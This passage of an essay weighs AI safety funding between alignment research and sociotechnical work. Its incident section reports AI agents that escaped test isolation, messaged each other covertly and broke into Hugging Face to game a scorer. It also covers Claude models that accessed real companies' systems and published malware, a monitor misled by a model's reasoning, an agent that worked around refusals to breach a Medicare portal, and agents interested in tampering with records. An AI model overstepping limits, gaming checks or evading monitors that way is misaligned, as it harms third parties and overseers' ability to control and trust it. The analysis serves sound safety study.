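The claim about legislation is too broad, because companies adopt alignment methods without a law when the methods make their products more useful, as training on human feedback did. The claim is much stronger for methods that slow a company down, which is why Irving also wants government pressure. But a law that requires a safe training method achieves little until someone has invented one. The argument therefore implies that legislation is more valuable where good methods exist, and that research is more valuable where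 a law is likely to pass.

Work that can absorb more money won't necessarily use it well, either. A 30-second Super Bowl advertisement costs $10 million, by the blog's figures. The blog's evidence on films is discouraging. *The AI Doc*, a documentary with an Oscar-winning director and good reviews, took $713,480 at the American box office, or about 64,000 tickets. *The Social Dilemma*, a film about social media, reached 100 million households because Netflix put it on every subscriber's home screen. The blog concludes that future films should aim for streaming from the start, but a donor who funds a film can't be sure that Netflix will promote it.

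The case for political spending is better. The AI industry spent $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, the blog reports, while the CAIS Action Fund, one of the groups lobbying for AI safety, spent $310,000. This compares a whole industry with one organisation, so it exaggerates the imbalance. Still, a few million dollars could probably multiply the safety side's lobbying. A few billion might not help as much per dollar, because Congress has a limited number of members with limited time to meet lobbyists. Voters' interest is also low. In a Yale poll in spring 2026, AI ranked near the bottom of 30 issues, at 24%, compared with 84% for the cost of living.

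The blog's own research proposals weaken its claim that research can't absorb the money. It suggests recruiting senior machine learning researchers from AI companies, where most earn between $500,000 and $1 million a year, and buying computing clusters for safety work. A thousand such researchers would cost up to $1 billion a year in salaries alone. Research can absorb billions at those prices, but it would be hard to find a thousand people who would do better work than cheaper researchers.

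Coefficient Giving's recent grants, including $160 million for Resolution, are the strongest evidence that alignment research can use larger sums. However, a commitment only shows what a funder expects the money to achieve, and Resolution is too new to have produced much evidence either way.

The Counterfactual quotes Julian Hazell, then a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, as writing that his team had roughly tripled both its staff and its grants in a year while the impact per dollar stayed about the same. If so, returns in the field had not yet begun to fall sharply. But the team was judging its own grants, most of which could not have shown results within a year.

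When Coefficient Giving was still called Open Philanthropy, Peter Favaloro, who worked on its technical grants, said that a lack of grantmakers had held the organization back. He added that when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. More grantmakers would solve only the first problem unless they also helped create new projects.

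### The scarcity of grantmakers

Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide are AI safety grantmakers, and expected them to direct more than $1 billion a year soon. At $1 billion, that is $17 million to $33 million each. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money could take years to reach anyone.

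When grantmakers are short of time, the best grant may not be the one that does the most good per dollar. Suppose a grantmaker can investigate only one more grant this month. A $20 million grant to an alignment laboratory would do 20 units of good, and a $1 million grant to a policy group would do three. If the money would otherwise sit unspent, the grantmaker should choose the laboratory, even though the policy grant does three times as much good per dollar. A funder who makes a run of large technical grants may therefore still think that governance work does more good per dollar.

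*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post by Coefficient Giving staff, explains that finding founders for projects nobody has proposed takes far more staff time per dollar than their other grantmaking. The team closed an open call for proposals to make time for this work. So a busy funder moves the least money per hour in neglected areas with few existing organisations, even though the usual argument for neglectedness would favour them.

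The shortage may soon get worse. Anthropic's stock market listing valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, and its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The article also cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving across all causes. If a twentieth of that went to AI safety, it would be about $1.9 billion a year, slightly more than one estimate of the field's total for 2026.

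Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring, so the money will take time to arrive. It may never reach those levels, because the amount depends on how AI companies fare on the stock market (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*).

In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, a November post for the Funding Strategy Week discussion, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter said that Claude put the chance at 10%, but that they would have guessed higher themselves. Chen suspects that two of the field's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, have much of their wealth tied to AI.

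Another commenter suggested that this might not matter, because money for AI safety would be worth much less after a crash. The reasoning seems to be that a crash would probably coincide with slower AI progress and so leave more time. If that is right, donations will be largest when AI is advancing fastest and organisations have the least time to hire. This favours building up both kinds of organisation before the money arrives, and avoiding long commitments that only a booming stock market could pay for, such as a large permanent staff.

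### What a funder's choices reveal

A funder's AI safety grants are a poor guide to what it values, because its spending also depends on where its money came from, what the law allows and what its staff can judge.

In the early days of large AI grants, technology billionaires were more likely to fund work on AI's benefits, while foundations without technology money focused more on its dangers, according to Dervishi's *Foundations seek to advance AI for good* (2023). Facebook co-founder Moskovitz and Skype co-founder Tallinn are important exceptions. Both pay for research on whether advanced AI could threaten humanity, as Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) describes.

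American law bars charities from supporting political candidates and limits their lobbying. Open Philanthropy warned applicants for its governance grants that law or policy might limit its awards. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* advises small donors that some partisan organisations and candidates need their money because they can't accept certain kinds of institutional funding. A foundation that thought an election campaign was the best use of its next dollar might have to fund alignment research instead, and outsiders couldn't tell from the grant that it preferred the campaign.

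Some limits are voluntary. Anthropic is putting 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund and says the fund's equity will not pay for lobbying or political donations, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*. This reduces the risk that the company will use charity to influence its regulators, but it also keeps one of the largest new pools of money out of the political work that The Counterfactual considers most urgent.

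A stake in an AI company creates a more direct conflict of interest. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% share of OpenAI was worth about $130 billion a year ago, The New Indian Express reports. A law that cut the company's value by a tenth would have cost the foundation $13 billion, roughly 50 times what it may give to AI safety in 2026. Alignment research that made OpenAI's products more reliable would tend to raise the stake's value. The foundation's directors might still support a strict law, and these figures don't show that money has influenced their grants. But if they spent heavily on alignment and little on regulation, outsiders couldn't tell whether safety was the reason.

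The Counterfactual post was an entry in a competition that asked what entrants would do if they ran the OpenAI Foundation, and it includes a note expressing doubt that the foundation would allow this plan. Funders without such stakes have an advantage here, though Chen's suspicion about Moskovitz and Tallinn suggests that few of the largest donors may be in that position.

The form of a grant can also determine what kind of work it supports. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, one of the company's products, to study open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The company had recently released two such models. The credits may pay for good experiments, but they are little use to a lawyer who studies liability or a team that wants to observe doctors at work.

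Funding also depends on what grantmakers can evaluate. The blogger thezvi (2025), who has recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund three times, reports in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* working well beyond the required hours in the last two rounds, but still being unable to seriously investigate every promising application and relying heavily on rules of thumb. Under that pressure, a machine learning specialist will probably find it easier to recognise good interpretability research than a good plan for hospital procedures. A funder that hires mostly one kind of specialist may sincerely conclude that their field has the best projects.

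Researchers also respond to what funders want. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, told The New Indian Express that nonprofits tend to reorient their programmes "toward where the money is". If alignment grants attract researchers who later say in a survey that alignment is promising, their answers partly reflect the funders' earlier judgement.

Some of the sources in this debate also have financial ties to one another. O'Brien works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which has received an $11.5 million grant from Coefficient Giving. 80,000 Hours discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. Neither tie shows that the work is biased, and O'Brien and colleagues published their ratings in full. But agreement between these organisations about priorities is weaker evidence than if they had reached their views independently.

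### Whether researchers are interchangeable

Hiring for alignment takes people away from sociotechnical work only if they would otherwise have done it. Suppose alignment organisations hire 100 people. Sixty are mathematicians or machine learning specialists with no interest in policy, 25 are engineers who could have tested models for a regulator instead, and 15 are managers and operations staff. Sociotechnical work then loses at most 40 people, and fewer if it can find replacements.

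Some organizations recruit from outside AI safety. Tsimerman's institute hopes to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January and to have 30 to 100 by September 2027, according to Astral Codex Ten. Few of them would otherwise have done sociotechnical work, and the campaign staff and film producers whom The Counterfactual wants to hire would not have done alignment research. The two kinds of work hardly compete for these people, so a funder with enough money could expand both.

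Engineers who work between the two fields are a different case. *Ten AI safety projects I'd like people to work on* recommends "technical AI governance", which includes working out how a government could enforce rules on computing power and how auditors could verify claims about a model without making it less secure. This work requires many of the skills that alignment laboratories want. Training programmes also recruit for both fields. MATS, a 12-week fellowship, has separate tracks for empirical research, theory, security, and policy and governance, according to Astral Codex Ten's summary of its latest call. If MATS has a fixed number of places, each policy fellow it accepts leaves one fewer place for alignment researchers.

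Higher salaries can draw these people away even if no funder cuts a budget. Coefficient Giving is encouraging higher salaries, and The Counterfactual wants offers close to those of AI companies. A regulator or a hospital would struggle to match such pay. A large increase in alignment funding could therefore take engineers from public bodies that test models. Irving himself left Britain's AI Security Institute to co-found Resolution. A funder who pays for a new alignment organisation might also need to support salaries in assurance to keep staff numbers there from falling.

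People who do no research may be the most able to move between alignment and sociotechnical work. A good operations manager can run an alignment laboratory or a policy institute. According to The Counterfactual, the main fellowships train researchers, and until recently none prepared people for operations, communications, recruitment or fundraising. The first programme to do so, the Generator Residency, planned only 15 to 30 places for its first group.

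Founders face a similar choice. Coefficient Giving thinks many people, especially staff at AI companies, could achieve more by starting their own projects. Its Project Tailwind funds technical safety work or the infrastructure around it, offering up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation. Someone who accepts will probably not start an auditing firm or a policy institute that year. Grantmakers face the same choice every week, because the time they spend on a laboratory's budget leaves less for finding someone to found the auditing firm.

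## What the AI incidents of 2026 show about allocation

Experts and funders mostly have to guess what extra safety work would achieve. More direct evidence came in 2026, when AI agents broke into the computer systems of several real organisations and the companies running the agents published detailed reports. In the three cases below, the model behaved badly, the controls around it were missing or weak, and people were slow to notice or respond. Because several safeguards failed, these cases don't give funders a clear reason to put more money into just one kind.

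### The Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit flaws in software. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. The agents found a way to leave one another messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents shared more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Two of the investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, one of Coefficient Giving's largest grantees. They took no payment from OpenAI.

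Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. The agents had misunderstood the scorer, and the attack did not raise their scores.

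OpenAI identified four faults in the models' behaviour: cheating, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. Complex cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Even so, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in, while a few refused.

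The controls also failed. The isolated test environment depended on software with previously unknown flaws. OpenAI ran the tests without the safeguards it gives customers and without the monitors that check a model's reasoning for signs of trouble. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

The organisational failure began in late May, when an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. The managers who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not realise how significant these observations were. They fixed the problem they knew about, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

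An alignment researcher would probably emphasise that hundreds of agents carried on after recognising that they shouldn't. Better isolation might have stopped them this time, but a more capable model could escape that too. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a "major warning shot" and thought it might be the last.

A system safety engineer would probably start with the test itself, in which OpenAI gave persistent agents impossible tasks and no acceptable way to stop, in an environment nobody was watching closely. The engineer would also ask why a warning in May had not prevented the tests from resuming in July. The two specialists could hold their views without disputing each other's facts.

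In a later experiment, OpenAI ran similar tests with the standing instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, and the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. This is a large effect for measures that OpenAI already had, and it seems to favour system controls. But an instruction restrains a model only if training has taught the model to follow instructions, so the experiment doesn't separate the value of system controls from the value of alignment work.

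### Anthropic's change of diagnosis

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models were doing hacking exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment.

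In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data and continued after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published malware on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it. An unreleased research model broke into another company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic initially considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and tasks. The models had received false information about their surroundings, and Anthropic thought they were arguably reasonable to treat what they found as part of a simulation.

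In September, Anthropic withdrew this diagnosis. Its researchers had restarted the models from various points in the original runs and changed the evidence the models saw. Stronger hints that the environment was real had little effect on Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model, which had stopped by itself according to the July account, continued its attack in most of the reruns.

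Anthropic concluded that the models had two alignment problems: they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and they were willing to risk harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic also reported a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

The incidents did not change between July and September, but a funder might have paid for better test environments after reading the first report and for alignment research after reading the second. Any spending rule based on a diagnosis has to allow for the diagnosis being wrong, especially in the first few weeks.

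The second account still included the operational failures. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. The earliest of the three incidents in the July report had gone unnoticed for about three months. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar doubted that the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

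A system safety engineer could point out that Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. An alignment researcher could reply that in a separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the institute had deliberately given it access. Many useful agents need the internet, so they can't be completely isolated.

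Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the behaviour. One monitor, which reviews records after the event, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. This is an example of the overlap that worried Dung and Mai, since a fault in the model also disabled a control. A funder could respond by paying for a better-aligned model or for a monitor that relies less on the model's reasoning.

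The models' faults may also have had an organisational cause. Anthropic suspects that flawed training environments, which can reward a model for cheating, contributed to the incidents. By spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than it could check them, and human reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed automated warnings. When researchers trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to cheat, it attacked in 38% of runs of a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, while eight ordinary Claude models never did.

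An alignment researcher would see this as a training problem, and a system safety engineer would see it as poor quality control. Both might recommend hiring more people to check training environments. The reviewers' salaries could then count as either alignment or sociotechnical spending, even though the work would be the same.

### The Medicare portal

The third case began with a less dangerous task. In June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved some non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

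At the level of the model, the agent met refusals and worked around them. At the level of the system, it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and the portal was an old one with a security flaw. The slow response afterwards is unusually well documented, because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the main dates:

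| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing old runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a government mailbox for tips from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw |
| Nine days after the email | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learn of the breach |

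Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary hearing in October that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and wanted to deal with their technical counterparts. He accepted that this was inadequate, according to TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza*.

An alignment researcher might find the Medicare case the most worrying of the three, although it did the least damage, because the agent had an ordinary research task and nobody had asked it to hack anything. Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its own incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where a model isn't told to carry out a cyberattack. The Medicare case doesn't refute that view, because the agent was another company's model and ran with fewer safeguards than customers' agents do, but it is a reason for caution.

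A system safety engineer could reply that a human intruder might have exploited the same flaw, and that alignment research would not have repaired the portal or shortened the twelve weeks between the break-in and the email. OpenAI has since changed its notification rules. Kwon told the hearing that the company had notified the New South Wales government of another breach within 48 hours.

That improvement probably cost little compared with training a model, but it would not have prevented the June break-in, because faster notification helps only after something has gone wrong. A funder comparing it with alignment research would be weighing a cheap way to limit damage against a more expensive and less certain way to prevent it.

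### How companies and governments responded

Anthropic's best-known shift of staff is weak evidence of how it responded to the incidents. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers from model training to safeguards and security. Anthropic says the effort began in early April, more than three months before it discovered the incidents, although ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents the engineers' move as part of the response to them. The effort was temporary, and most teams had met their targets by early summer.

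The move is also weak evidence about the balance between alignment and sociotechnical work. The people came from product development and model training, so Anthropic did not have to cut alignment research to find them. The effort also did not address the weakness behind the July report, since Anthropic admits that it overlooked evaluations, especially those involving outside partners.

After finding the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It now asks outside testers to do three things that don't require a research breakthrough: verify isolation before every evaluation, state what is out of bounds, and confirm that each challenge has a solution.

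OpenAI paused a form of training for its latest models and moved staff to "security, safety, and alignment", without saying how many went to each. It is using much more computing power for monitoring, and is also training models to stop safely when a task is impossible. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company strengthened the model, the controls and the organisation at once. This is sensible after an accident with several causes, but it doesn't show which measure OpenAI thinks achieves the most per dollar.

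In late August, OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned training run while it looked for more evidence of alignment through smaller runs and evaluations. The company reports that its safety work after the breach brought significant costs and delays to its research. Such delays may cost more than many safety programmes, but they would not appear in any count of safety spending.

In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare breach, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The recommendations include mandatory safety standards, deadlines for reporting incidents, and a regulator that can evaluate models independently and impose penalties. UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies* reports that a parliamentary committee had separately recommended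 independent safety audits.

If parliament passes the necessary laws, developers and the government will both have to spend more on assurance. But the government was always likely to respond with rules, because it doesn't train the models. Developers can retrain a model within months but cannot create a regulator. Each response therefore reflects what the institution can do as well as its view of the cause.

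### Why every report finds several failures

These incidents support the premise that both sides share. Well-behaved models would not have attacked real companies just because they had internet access, and sound isolation would have contained at least some badly behaved ones. But a breach of a test environment usually requires both a badly behaved model and weak isolation, so an investigator who looks for both will find them, however common each one is.

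Suppose, with made-up numbers, that two companies each run 100,000 tests. At the first, the model tries to break into a real system in one test in 1,000, and isolation fails in one in 10. At the second, the model tries in one test in 10, and isolation fails in one in 1,000. If the failures are independent, each company should expect 10 breaches, and investigators of every breach at either company will conclude that both the model and the isolation failed.

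At either company, halving either failure rate would cut the expected number of breaches to five, so, as with other backups, the funder should choose whichever rate is cheaper to halve. That might well be the rate for isolation at the first company and for the model's behaviour at the second. The two companies' incident reports would look the same, so the funder could not use them to tell which company was which.

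A funder would learn more from near misses, such as tests in which a model tried to escape and failed, or could have reached real systems but didn't. Anthropic has started to collect the necessary records. After finding the fourth incident, it scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found no other cases as serious. Calculating failure rates would also require knowing how many runs had open internet access and how many gave the model any reason to misuse it.

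Incident reports can also lead to double counting, as happens when people evaluate overlapping safeguards separately. Better training, isolation that worked and quick escalation might each have prevented the Hugging Face breach, but their advocates can't all use the full damage it caused to justify their budgets.

### Few cases, and not a random sample

All three cases come from two companies and involve models in training or testing. The law firm Lowenstein cautions in its note on Anthropic's report that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". These agents also ran with fewer safeguards than customers' agents do, so the cases may exaggerate how often system controls would be missing in ordinary use. Bad behaviour by models is also easier to see in these conditions, because fewer controls interrupt it.

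The public also learns only about incidents that somebody finds and discloses. Anthropic began its search because OpenAI reported a breach, and neither of the two affected organisations it first managed to reach had noticed anything. Nolan (2026) reports in *Fortune* that OpenAI confirmed another incident, in which its agents took over a German wiki, only after Reuters wrote about it. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that companies still decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents, although OpenAI and Anthropic have both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a law requiring disclosure.

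Break-ins are easier to recognise than many other harms because they leave records and have identifiable victims. A hospital agent that gradually makes doctors less careful, by contrast, might never produce an incident report. A budget based on known break-ins would probably give too much to computer security and too little to slower harms like this.

Press attention can distort priorities further. In August, most coverage of an Anthropic risk report focused on the company's higher estimate of the risk from misaligned models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argues that the report's most serious disclosure was an eleven-month gap in the safeguards meant to keep models from helping people build biological weapons. Whether or not that is right, the failure that gets the most attention may not be the most dangerous or the cheapest to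 fix.

Independent investigation helps, but so far it has been partial. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and focused on the agents' behaviour during one week of July. They did not examine how OpenAI had investigated the incident or what it planned to change, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The public therefore has independent evidence about the models in that case, but relies mainly on OpenAI's account of the organisational failures.

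According to The Decoder, METR has since called for fuller investigations that trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and check whether a developer's planned fixes would work. These could take weeks or months. So some of the evidence that might justify spending more or less on alignment will have to come from assurance work.

The largest uncertainty concerns systems more capable than these. OpenAI warns that "future incidents may not resemble this one". Investigators could reconstruct the July attack largely because the agents wrote down what they were doing and why. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents whose records they studied showed clear interest in tampering with those records, although in the cases they saw, the agents aimed to fool the automatic scorer, not people. A more capable model trying to mislead its overseers might leave much less evidence.

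Irving would probably take this as a reason to fund alignment research before monitoring stops working. Someone who expects capabilities to advance more slowly could answer that companies aren't yet fully using the monitoring they have, since OpenAI had working monitors in July but did not apply them to these tests.
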